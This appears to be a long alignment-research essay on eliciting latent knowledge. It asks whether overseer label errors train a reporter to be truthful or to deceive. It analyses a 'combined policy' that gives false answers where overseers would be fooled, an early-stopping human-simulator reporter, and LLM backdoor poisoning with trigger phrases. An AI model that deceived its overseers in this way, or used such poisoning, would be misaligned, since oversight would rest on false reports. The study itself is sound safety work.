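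They also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100 labels, they judged 13 to be wrong. If a predictor had copied all 47 mistakes and missed all 38 correct labels, discarding the suspicious labels would improve the truthful reporter's score relative to the predictor's by only 9 questions, while correcting the mistakes and keeping the rest would improve it by 94.

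As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the flipped labels, but when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. Min and colleagues also chose the trusted comparisons to expose a bias they already knew about. An overseer who doesn't know about the transistor attack can't choose comparisons to expose it.

Developers can also direct human effort to the labels that a model rates as unlikely. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels a set of comparisons, and a reward model is trained on those labels. People then recheck comparisons where the reward model's scores contradict the training labels. According to the paper, this matched full human annotation on two datasets with 6% to 7% of the human work.

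The method also saves work by automatically flipping the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. That makes sense when those labels conflict with a pattern that is generally right. In the vault, the pattern might be that the diamond is safe when the picture looks normal. Flipping would then change the team's correct verdict about flaw 9 to a wrong one.

Modelling the labeller's errors can make label repairs more accurate. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines a prediction of the correct label with an estimate of how labels become corrupted. On a collection of news articles with 20% label noise, the combination had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with 9.9% for the prediction alone. Training on the repaired labels raised a classifier's accuracy to 75.5%, a relative gain of about 6%.

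### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

The more developers spend on each label, the fewer they can collect. Mallen and Belrose studied this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), pricing each correct label at $1 and each label from a weak model at $0.10. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

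| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best when the budget was too small for enough correct ones, but weak labels were no longer worth buying when the budget was large.

The mix of labels that is best for accuracy may not be best for truthfulness. Suppose a budget buys either 10,000 ordinary verdicts, on which the truthful reporter has its usual lead of 3 percentage points, or 1,000 careful ones. The predictor fails to match a correct verdict on 8% of the careful ones and copies a mistake on 0.5%, so the truthful reporter leads by 7.5 points. That lead is larger per label but amounts to only 75 questions, compared with 300 for the ordinary verdicts. If the total lead has to outweigh a fixed complexity penalty, the ordinary verdicts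 give the truthful reporter more support.

Larger models may need fewer labels. In Mallen and Belrose's tests on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew but did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten labels, although its earlier training may have made these questions especially easy for it.

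If ten labels were enough to train a reporter, developers could have a large team spend weeks on each. But the predictor's remaining errors would then have little chance to influence the result. Suppose that, as in the 10,000-question example, 4.8% of questions had a correct verdict that the predictor missed. A random set of ten would include none of these questions about 61% of the time. The truthful reporter and the predictor would then fit the labels equally well unless the overseer had made a mistake.

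## Do the remaining errors reward telling the truth or only knowing it?

Answering truthfully is only one way for a reporter to remove its remaining errors. It could also memorise the exceptions, build a better model of the overseer, or adopt the combined policy of working out the truth and then departing from it where the overseer is likely to be wrong. Each of these lowers the training loss, but developers can reliably learn that the diamond is gone after the transistor attack only if the reporter answers truthfully.

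### What each remedy costs

A reporter gains little by memorising the predictor's errors. Listing which 500 of 10,000 verdicts the predictor gets wrong takes about 2,860 bits. If the predictor is equally unsure about every verdict, encoding the labels with its help takes about the same number, so the list only moves those bits from the description of the labels to the description of the reporter. The list also doesn't help with new questions.

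A better model of the overseer also helps on new questions. Once the reporter has a shortcut for flaw 9, it will usually get the next case of that flaw right. But each shortcut covers only one kind of discovery, and the reporter will probably learn the most useful shortcuts first, so later ones will lower the loss by less.

Truthful answering takes a lot of work at the start, because the reporter has to translate the AI system's concepts into human ones. After that, the same translation works for every theft the AI system has recognised, however rare the method. The combined policy needs this translation too, plus some knowledge of the overseer's blind spots.

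| Remedy | Main cost | Answer to a new case of flaw 9: is the diamond there? | Answer after the transistor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise exceptions | Bits for every exception | Yes (false) | Yes (false) |
| Refine the model of the overseer | Bits and computation for every shortcut | No, if a shortcut covers it | Yes (false) |
| Answer truthfully | Translating the AI system's concepts | No | No |
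| Combined policy | Translation, plus a model of the overseer's mistakes | No | Yes (false), if it foresees the mistake |

### Truth as a clue to the verdict

A combined policy takes the true answer T and the question X, and applies some rule c to choose its own answer. One possible rule is to repeat T every time, which is truthful reporting. The best rule therefore can't do worse than truthful reporting:

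min over c of P(c(T, X) ≠ O) ≤ P(T ≠ O).

The same reasoning applies to log loss. If the AI system is sometimes mistaken, T can stand for its best estimate. The system could also ignore T and give the approximate predictor's answer, so the best combined policy can't do worse than the predictor either.

The inequality ignores how long the rule's description is and how much computation the rule takes to run. It also applies only to the best rule, and a badly learned one can match fewer of the overseer's labels than the true answers do. Each departure from the truth matches one more label if the overseer was wrong and one fewer if the overseer was right.

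In the 10,000-question example, suppose the combined policy predicts 150 of the overseer's 200 mistakes and raises 10 false alarms, in which it gives a false answer because it wrongly predicts that the overseer will be fooled. It then misses 60 labels, 50 from the mistakes it didn't predict and 10 from the false alarms.

| Reporter | Labels missed | Average log loss (nats) | False answers | False answers where the overseer is wrong |
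|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate predictor | 500 | 0.199 | 660 | 180 |
| Truthful reporter | 200 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined policy | 60 | 0.035 | 160 | 150 |

The log losses assume that each reporter's confidence matches how often it is right. For the combined policy, that means about 94% confidence in the verdict when the policy departs from the truth and 99.5% when it doesn't.

Replacing the predictor with the combined policy removes 500 false answers, but 470 of those were on questions the overseer had already answered correctly. Where the overseer was wrong, false answers fall only from 180 to 150. Developers would get a reporter that improves mostly on questions they could have answered without it, and only slightly on the ones they need it for.

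The combined policy is an example of the instrumental policy that Christiano described in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes implies that the best possible reporter would be dishonest in the same way.

### What knowing the truth is worth

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, define the benefit of an extra piece of information as the amount by which it lowers the best achievable loss. Under log loss, this benefit is a quantity called conditional mutual information. For someone who already has the predictor's answer H and wants to know the overseer's verdict O, the benefit of learning the truth T is

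I(O; T | H) = (uncertainty about O given H) − (uncertainty about O given both H and T).

Suppose that in the 10,000-question example, every combination of right and wrong answers splits evenly between yes and no. Knowing only the predictor's answer leaves 0.199 nats of uncertainty about each verdict. Also knowing the truth reduces that to 0.053 nats, so I(O; T | H) is about 0.146 nats per question.

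Jiao and colleagues prove that when there are at least three possible answers, mutual information is the only measure of this kind, apart from a choice of scale, that meets a basic consistency condition. With yes/no answers, other measures also meet it, including a count of errors. By that count, learning the truth reduces the missed labels from 500 to 200. This reduction of 300 is the same as the truthful reporter's lead earlier.

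The predictor's answer is also useful to a model that already knows the truth, because it reduces the model's uncertainty about each verdict from 0.098 to 0.053 nats. Such a model would therefore still gain 0.045 nats per question by keeping its old shortcuts.

When the truth and the predictor's answer differ, the overseer sides with the truth in 480 of 660 cases, or 73%. A reporter that knew only the truth and the predictor's answer, and had to give a single answer, would do best by always giving the true one. If it could state a probability, it would assign 73% to an answer it knew was true. To do better by giving outright false answers, it would need more information about the overseer, such as whatever lets the combined policy identify 150 mistakes.

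I(O; T | H) is the most that a model can gain by learning the truth, T, and using it in whatever way best predicts the overseer's verdict, which need not mean reporting T. If an overseer always gave the opposite of the true answer, the truth would determine every verdict and I(O; T | H) would be as large as possible, yet a truthful reporter would match none of the verdicts. The quantity therefore measures the pressure to compute the truth, but the pressure to report it also depends on how often, and how predictably, the overseer is wrong.

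The gain also depends on how much computation the predictor can do. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extend the theory of usable information to measure what one signal adds to another. They train one small classifier, called a probe, on a baseline signal, and another on the baseline plus a neural network's internal representation. The difference between the two probes' scores is what the representation adds.

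Hewitt and colleagues used the method to study how language models represent parts of speech. A word's identity usually reveals its part of speech, so a representation that encoded only the exceptions would do worse than the word alone in a direct comparison. It would still add information that the word doesn't provide. In a direct comparison, the later layers of a language model called RoBERTa seemed to lose information about parts of speech. The researchers found that the lost information was what the word already revealed, while the additional information lasted into deeper layers.

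Developers could use the same method on a reporter. One probe would predict the overseer's verdicts from the approximate predictor's answers, and another would also use the AI system's internal calculations. Developers could then credit the system for recognising unusual attacks even if simple shortcuts worked better on ordinary nights. But a higher score for the second probe wouldn't prove that the system's knowledge of the truth explained the improvement, because its calculations might contain a better model of the overseer.

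### When the correction does not pay

The combined policy has the lowest loss in the example, but it is also the most complicated. Suppose again that an honest reporter takes 10,000 bits and the predictor takes 2,000, the round numbers from *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (Christiano, 2021). If a correction for the overseer's mistakes takes another 2,000 bits, the combined policy takes 12,000.

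With those figures, the combined policy has a shorter total description than the predictor after about 42,000 questions. The truthful reporter would need about 55,000 questions to have a shorter description than the predictor, and by then the combined policy's description is shorter than both. The truthful reporter never has the shortest description of the three, no matter how much data there is.

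This changes if the overseer makes a hundred times fewer mistakes, only 2 in 10,000. Suppose the correction still predicts three-quarters of them and its false alarms fall in proportion, while the predictor still misses 500 verdicts. The truthful reporter then has the shortest description for between about 28,000 and just over a million questions. Beyond that, there are enough mistakes for the correction to save more description length than it adds.

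| | Overseer wrong on 200 in 10,000 | Overseer wrong on 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss saved by truthfulness over the predictor, per question | 0.100 nats | 0.197 nats |
| Further loss saved by the correction, per question | 0.063 nats | 0.0013 nats |
| Dataset sizes at which the truthful reporter has the shortest description | None | About 28,000 to 1,050,000 questions |

Extra data never outweighs a complexity penalty that is added to every question. A stronger penalty can rule out the correction, but it might also rule out the honest translation. The penalty can select the truthful reporter only if each extra bit of complexity used for translation lowers the loss by more than each bit used for the correction.

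In the original example, replacing the predictor with the truthful reporter lowers the loss by about 0.013 nats per thousand extra bits, while the correction lowers it by about 0.031 nats per thousand. Any penalty strong enough to remove the correction would therefore also favour the predictor over the truthful reporter. With a hundred times fewer mistakes, the reductions are about 0.025 and 0.0007 respectively, and a wide range of penalties would select the truthful reporter.

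The correction may also bring no gain if the overseer's mistakes are common but hard to predict individually. Suppose that 150 of the 200 mistakes fall in a recognisable group of 1,000 questions, but the model can't tell which ones. Reversing all its answers in that group would gain 150 matching labels and lose 850, so a reporter that gives single answers would score better by telling the truth. Under log loss, it would lower its confidence in the true answer to 85% in that group, but developers who read that the diamond was 85% likely to be gone would still be warned.

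### A reporter that stops early

Even a perfect set of labels would not remove every incentive to depart from the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that does so to save computation.

The example is a reply to a proposal to penalise all the computation behind an answer, including any of the predictor's work that the reporter consults. Suppose the predictor works through events in the order they happen. A truthful reporter can stop consulting it as soon as the robber takes the diamond. An overseer simulator has to continue until it knows whether people will ever see evidence of the theft, since the robber might, for instance, put a fake screen in front of the camera that later rips. The penalty therefore seems to favour truthfulness.

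But if consulting the predictor takes a lot of computation, it can be worth working hard to find a reason to stop. A truthful reporter inclined to answer "safe" would look for good enough evidence that the diamond will be safe. Another reporter could often stop sooner by concluding either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe it is safe.

Suppose a skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that no human will believe the diamond is gone. The reporter stops there and answers that the diamond is safe.

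If people's beliefs are always correct in training, accepting either conclusion gives the right label. The shortcut then doesn't reduce accuracy, and training can favour it if the data include even some cases where the human's belief becomes predictable before the truth does. Correcting overseer mistakes would not help, because training can produce this reporter even when the overseer makes none.

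The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised similar objections to several of the 197 proposals in its contest. Some of these proposals penalised a reporter for using too many of the predictor's internal values. ARC replied that a reporter might need fewer values to determine what a human will believe than to determine what is true, in which case it would be honest on some inputs and dishonest on others.

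Another proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, in the hope that each small step would preserve honesty. ARC objected that a predictor might start representing the world in a fundamentally different way. An honest reporter would suddenly need a complicated new part to translate the new representation, and adding a human simulator for that representation alone might be simpler. The resulting reporter would answer truthfully about knowledge stored in the old representation but imitate a human's answers about knowledge stored in the new one.

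### Honesty as a useful ingredient

Christiano and colleagues reply that honest reporting doesn't have to achieve the lowest loss. They would be happy to show that the reporter with the lowest loss contains a truthful translation. They think the hardest part of the problem is finding any training objective for which that translation is useful. The early-stopping reporter contains a truthful translation because it still has to work out the truth whenever it can't settle the question sooner. The combined policy in the 10,000-question example also contains one.

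If developers knew the reporter's other shortcuts, they could supply these themselves. They would search for a translator that gave good answers with a low penalty when combined with the shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts and use the translator alone. In the vault example, developers might supply the rule "answer 'safe' if nobody will be able to see a theft", so the learned part would not have to reproduce it. The penalty should also keep the learned part from becoming a simulator, provided that truthful translation is part of the best strategy.

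But developers generally don't know the shortcuts in advance, because which ones work well depends on details of the predictor, human reasoning and the training data. If the correction they provide is incomplete, training still rewards the learned part for supplying the rest. Suppose the correction covers 90 of the 150 overseer mistakes that the combined policy foresees. The learned part can still lower its loss by copying the other 60, and it will keep giving those 60 false answers after developers remove the correction. Providing too much is also risky, because if developers supplied a nearly complete model of the overseer, the learned part would have little left to predict and would not need to be truthful.

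Christiano and colleagues suggest that training could find the shortcuts in a form that people can use. In a method called imitative generalisation, training searches for information that helps an AI-assisted person do a task, instead of producing a model that does the task directly. Here the task would be to predict the labels using as little computation as possible. The useful information might include a translation of the predictor's concepts and tricks for anticipating the overseer. Developers would then ask the same person to use that information, without the tricks, to give answers that are actually good.

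For this to work, the search would have to find shortcuts at least as well as ordinary gradient descent does. Christiano and colleagues think people's prior knowledge might help, but putting the shortcuts into a usable form may be less efficient than letting a network combine them in its own way. They think the chance is below 50% that they could improve their penalties enough for a typical dishonest reporter to use truthful translation internally. The remaining errors could improve those odds, because they make the labels reward a model for working out what happened, whether or not it reports it.

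## Can gradient descent detect the remaining errors and respond with truthfulness?

Gradient descent only makes small changes to the current model, so training may never reach a truthful reporter even if one exists with a lower loss. The remaining errors can therefore push training toward truthfulness only if those small changes lead from the current model toward truthful answers.

### How hard each error pulls

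Suppose the reporter computes a score, converts it into a probability p that the label is "yes", and trains on log loss. Let y be 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then

p − y.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for a whole network. Each example contributes the difference between the predicted probability and the label, multiplied by how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The size of that difference, which is the pull on the score, is 0.95 for a wrong answer held with 95% confidence, 0.5 for an undecided answer, and 0.05 for a correct answer held with 95% confidence.

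A predictor with a 5% error rate gets about 50 of every 1,000 questions wrong. If it is 95% confident in every answer, the 50 errors push its confidence down with a total strength of 47.5, and the 950 correct answers push it up with the same total strength. Raising or lowering confidence on every question therefore doesn't lower the loss. Only a change that separates the missed questions from the others can lower it.

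A truth feature could separate them. Suppose the network contains a number t that is +1 when the AI system has worked out that the answer is "yes" and −1 when it has worked out "no", and let h represent the shortcuts' answer in the same way. The score is

z = s × h + w × t.

At first s is 2.94, which gives 95% confidence, and w is zero, so the reporter ignores the truth. In the 10,000-question example, the questions contribute to the gradient on w as follows.

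| Which answers match the verdict | Questions | Pull of each toward using the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts and truth | 9,320 | +0.05 | +466 |
| Truth only | 480 | +0.95 | +456 |
| Shortcuts only | 180 | −0.05 | −9 |
| Neither | 20 | −0.95 | −19 |
| All questions | 10,000 | | +894 |

The 180 copied mistakes have little opposing effect on training, because the predictor already fits those labels. If training adjusts only s and w, it converges to about s = 2.58 and w = 3.56. The reporter then always rates the true answer as more likely, with 73% confidence (calculated earlier) where the truth and the shortcuts disagree and 99.8% elsewhere. The shortcuts keep nearly nine-tenths of their original strength.

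Training next pulls the model toward the combined policy. Each copied mistake now pulls against the truth with strength 0.73. A feature that marked 150 of these mistakes and nothing else would receive a total pull of 109, about an eighth of what the truth feature received at the start. If both features were equally easy to reach, training would tend to learn the truth first and the correction for the overseer's mistakes later.

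Hedging weakens the first pull. The predictor that is certain on 9,000 questions and undecided on 1,000 gets no pull from the first group and a pull of 0.5 from each question in the second. The total pull toward the truth feature is then between 300 and 480, depending on how many of the copied mistakes are among the undecided questions.

In a language model, much of the signal may also disappear before it reaches most of the network. Godey and Artzi (2026) found in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the output layer, which turns a few thousand internal values into scores for a much larger vocabulary, suppressed 95% to 99% of the gradient's size. The remaining gradient pointed in a far from ideal direction. A reporter would avoid this bottleneck if it had a separate yes/no output instead of answering in ordinary text.

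### Whether the pulls add up

The truth feature receives a pull from every missed verdict that the AI system could have got right, while a shortcut receives one only from its own kind of case. Suppose the 480 correct verdicts that the predictor misses come from 96 kinds of discovery, each appearing in 5 of 10,000 questions. A shortcut for one kind then receives a total pull of 4.75, compared with 894 for the truth feature. A batch of 1,000 questions contains about 48 misses that pull towards the truth, but any given kind of discovery is absent from about 61% of batches.

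McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a measure of how well the pulls agree. The gradient noise scale, in its simplified form, is

sum of the variances of the individual examples' gradients / squared length of the average gradient.

The noise scale is small when most examples would change the model in the same way and large when they would change it in different ways. With batch size B, the theory predicts that a step makes 1 / (1 + noise scale / B) times as much progress as a noiseless step would.

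The same ratio can describe a single feature. In the example, it is about 5 questions for the truth feature and about 2,000 for a shortcut that covers one kind of discovery. With batches of 1,000, each training step would make over 99% of the possible progress on the truth feature and about a third on the shortcut. McCandlish and colleagues note that different components of a gradient can have very different noise scales. They also found that the overall scale usually rises during training, as the model learns what most examples share and is left with a mix of harder cases. A reporter's remaining errors may likewise become less coherent as its shortcuts improve.

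Later work has weakened the case for using the noise scale as a practical forecast. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how large a batch could grow before training became less efficient. For OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the noise scale underestimated that size by several orders of magnitude. The original theory assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and neither holds for these models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still treats the noise scale as a useful intuition but not an exact estimator.

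Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's change by the typical size of its recent gradients. Rare shortcuts therefore get larger steps than their weak gradients would otherwise produce, so the gap between 894 and 4.75 overstates the difference in learning speed.

The AI system also has to have a single truth feature. If it records each kind of theft in its own way, the reporter may need 96 separate translations, each with as little support as the matching shortcut.

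### When a shortcut uses up the signal

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave the name *gradient starvation* to the way frequent features slow the learning of infrequent ones. Once a feature fits an example, the prediction error p − y is close to zero, and the example provides little gradient for learning anything else. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that a stronger feature can suppress a weaker one in this way in a simplified network with two features. Its example is a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Once a network learns to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess, although the book contains the information.

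In one of its experiments, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training images, colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, while the digit's shape matched it only 75% of the time because of deliberate label noise. In the test images, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning from familiar examples, raised test accuracy to 68.4% and lowered training accuracy to 70.0%.

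Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so this experiment resembles the case where a reporter's shortcuts match more labels than the truth does. The remedy helped because the network learned shape as well as colour. However, the researchers used test images to choose the remedy's settings, which developers can't do for attacks they don't know about.

Starvation reduces the half of the pull toward truth that comes from questions where the shortcuts and the truth are both right. If confidence on those questions rises from 95% to 99.9%, their contribution falls from 466 to about 9. Starvation doesn't affect the other half, which comes from the predictor's confident misses, because no shortcut fits them.

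But a network can still learn too little from rare examples. Blond men made up 0.85% of the photographs in a hair-colour task, and ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% on the worst group. A version of the penalty on output scores raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in transformers, where features of syntax dominate the updates and slow the learning of features that carry meaning.

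Model size changes the picture. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyse a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. It keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as

how often the task appears × how much the feature contributes to it.

In a small network, common tasks compete for every available direction. An update from a rare task fades before the next example of that task arrives, so the network has to start learning it again from almost nothing. A larger network can finish learning the common tasks, after which their gradients become weak and stop overwriting what the network learned from the rare task.

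Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added artificial tasks to the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. They also compared each batch's gradient with the direction that would most improve performance on one of these tasks. Gradients from ordinary text were almost perpendicular to that direction in the 1-billion-parameter model, but often conflicted with it in the 20-million-parameter model. Developers could similarly check whether the gradients from a reporter's different missed verdicts point toward a shared truth feature.

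A large reporter is therefore more likely to detect rare discoveries such as flaw 9. Under the utility rule, it would learn a truth feature that helped with all 480 missed verdicts before a shortcut that helped with only 5. It would also have more capacity to keep the shortcuts.

### Which pattern becomes the rule

Networks that train on partly wrong labels often learn the general pattern first and memorise the exceptions later. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens even in a simple linear model with two classes. At the start, every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines its direction. As the model fits the majority, the size of p − y shrinks for those examples and grows for the mislabelled ones, which eventually dominate the gradient.

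*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) shows how long the first phase can last in small networks trained with 20% to 80% of their labels randomly corrupted. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples at the lowest noise rate and 83% at the highest. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass.

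For a reporter that relies on shortcuts, however, the team's correct verdict about flaw 9 is an exception. Training first learns the simplest pattern that fits most of the labels. If that pattern is "safe when the picture looks normal", training at first ignores the discovery of flaw 9 and may later memorise it. If the pattern is the truth, training at first ignores the overseer's mistakes and may later memorise them, though it may learn mistakes that follow a simple rule early on.

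To study how transformers memorise exceptions, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small models on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems. After step 5,000, they began to give the wrong answers from the training data. Even then, for about half of these problems, the correct first digit was readable at an intermediate layer before the final layer replaced it.

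In a second task, the models had to combine two facts about fictional people. Removing the intermediate fact also damaged their recall of wrong answers that they could have memorised without it, so the models had built these exceptions on the correct reasoning. This is close to a combined policy. It suggests that a model can learn the overseer's mistakes without losing a truthful translation, but also that the translation can survive without controlling the answer.

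Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found the same coexistence under much heavier noise. They trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks answered new problems poorly, but keeping only the main frequency in each neuron's weights recovered an almost perfect rule. The order of learning differed, though. When every update used the whole dataset, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones from the start, as did a network trained on handwritten digits. Stopping training early is therefore not a dependable way to get a reporter that is still truthful.

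Limiting how much of the model can change may help. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which methods that adjust only a small part of a language model withstood 20% to 60% label noise better than full fine-tuning, which they attributed to the methods' limited capacity to memorise. A reporter trained this way would be less able to learn exceptions, but also less able to learn a complicated translation.

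### Competition under weight decay

A network that has already fitted its labels can still change its method. In a phenomenon called grokking, it first memorises the training examples and much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change as a competition between circuits, the internal mechanisms that produce its answers. Training minimises

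log loss + α × ½ × (size of the parameters)²,

where the second term is weight decay and α sets its strength. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small parameters. Weight decay gradually shifts strength from less efficient circuits to more efficient ones.

A memorising circuit needs larger parameters for every new example, while a general rule doesn't, so the rule is more efficient above some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues confirmed this for addition modulo 113. They also correctly predicted that a network that had learned the rule would return to memorising if training continued on a small enough subset of the data.

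A growing list of shortcuts resembles the memorising circuit, and a translation that works for every theft resembles the rule. More varied discoveries would then make truthfulness more efficient relative to the shortcuts. But the comparison breaks down because Varma and colleagues assume that both circuits fit the training data, and a truthful reporter can't fit it if the overseer errs. Their explanation also requires that nothing lie between the two circuits, whereas an approximate predictor can add shortcuts one at a time, each somewhat general.

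Grokking can also happen without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues acknowledged. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned general solutions without weight decay while their parameters grew.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, emphasise speed instead. They measured how long small transformers took to memorise random labels and how long they took to learn modular division. Memorisation took about

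12 × exp(11.1 × f)

passes through the data, where f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the labels would fill. That is about 37 passes if they fill a tenth of it and about 1,030 if they fill four-tenths. Small models often learned the rule first, even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything. Larger models memorised first, because the same labels filled less of their capacity.

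A large reporter is especially likely to memorise a small set of verdicts before it learns to translate, so a supply of fresh questions is more important.

### Half-built routes to the truth

In the example with s and w, the truth feature was connected directly to the answer. Suppose instead that its signal passes through two links in series, with strengths a and b, so that w = a × b. The gradient for each link's strength is then the gradient for w multiplied by the other link's strength.

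| Strength of each link | Pull on each link, per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 894 |
| 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 |

A rare shortcut that is one step from the answer has a pull of 4.75, so learning it starts faster than learning a truthful route whose two links each have a strength of 0.001. As one of those links strengthens, the pull on the other grows, so learning can start slowly and then speed up sharply. Varma and colleagues used this two-link arrangement in a simulation to make the general rule slower to learn than memorisation. If both links are exactly zero, gradient descent never starts learning the truthful route, however much that route would lower the loss.

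Training can also strengthen the route while it is still inaccurate. If an early translation gives the truth only 60% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over all kinds of questions, it still receives a pull of 179, a fifth of the full amount. But if it is right and wrong in exactly the same places as the shortcuts, it adds nothing to them and its pull is zero. Translating the easy cases first therefore helps only if it also produces some progress on the unusual ones.

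Pretraining may give a model much of what it needs to report truthfully. A simple linear probe can often separate true statements from false ones using a language model's internal values, and researchers call the pattern it reads a truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that simple probes are enough where a model represents truth distinctly, and that they generalise well to new kinds of statements and questions. If a linear probe can read a feature, one adjustable layer is enough to connect it to a reporter's answer, which is the favourable case in the table.

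The evidence is weaker for questions like those about the vault. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls facts, and break down when it has to compute and store intermediate results to judge a statement. Judging whether the diamond survived a complicated plan requires this kind of computation. Results also vary between layers, and asking the model to assess correctness changes the directions that probes find.

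*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models contain truth directions ranging from nearly universal to specific to a single domain. Probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. Post-training had moved the representation of such lies further from other kinds of falsehood. The probes' failure on these lies is the most worrying one for a reporter because it occurs where the truth and the expected verdict differ.

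People usually believe what is true about ordinary facts, so a direction that separates true statements from false ones on those facts might represent either the truth or what informed people would say. The missed verdicts can't distinguish these possibilities, because the overseer is right about them. Only cases like the transistor attack can, and in those cases the label matches what informed people would say rather than the truth.

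### How few examples can teach an exception

Gradient descent may be able to detect even rare errors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid a few malicious documents in the data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise when the data included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100.

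The 250 malicious documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet poisoning it took no more malicious documents. The number of malicious examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present.

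Such examples can affect training despite being rare, because the trigger is easy to recognise and almost nothing else in the data discourages the response to it. A truth feature could give flaw 9 a similar advantage by marking an otherwise ordinary night as one when someone stole the diamond. But an overseer's mistake can also have a recognisable trigger. If the AI system represents the transistor attack distinctly, a modest number of examples labelled "safe" could teach the reporter to answer "safe" whenever it detects that attack.

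The threshold of 250 may not apply to a yes/no reporter, but it illustrates the scale. At 5 cases in every 10,000 questions, developers would need 500,000 verdicts to collect 250 examples of flaw 9. If the 180 copied mistakes in every 10,000 questions all came from one kind of attack, developers would need fewer than 14,000 verdicts to collect 250 examples of it.

The learned exceptions were also narrow. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and phrases that resembled the trigger mostly did not cause the switch. A reporter that learned about flaw 9 in this way might remain wrong about flaw 10. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German response, so exceptions can fade if training no longer includes examples of them.

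How well a model learns harder patterns may depend on how the examples are spaced as well as how many there are. When Huang and colleagues gave language models the same number of examples of an artificial comparison task in less frequent bursts, the models learned it less well. Souly and colleagues, however, found that the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to learning the language switch. The trigger phrase for that switch is much simpler than the hidden ordering of a hundred symbols in Huang's task, and translating an AI system's knowledge is probably more like learning the ordering.

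### Answers the reporter never tries

So far, the reporter has been trained on labels that give the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it gets feedback only on the answers it tries. If a yes/no reporter gives the rewarded answer with probability q, the average gradient on its score is q × (1 − q), compared with 1 − q when it trains on labels.

| Probability of the rewarded answer | Pull when training on labels | Average pull in reinforcement learning |
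|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

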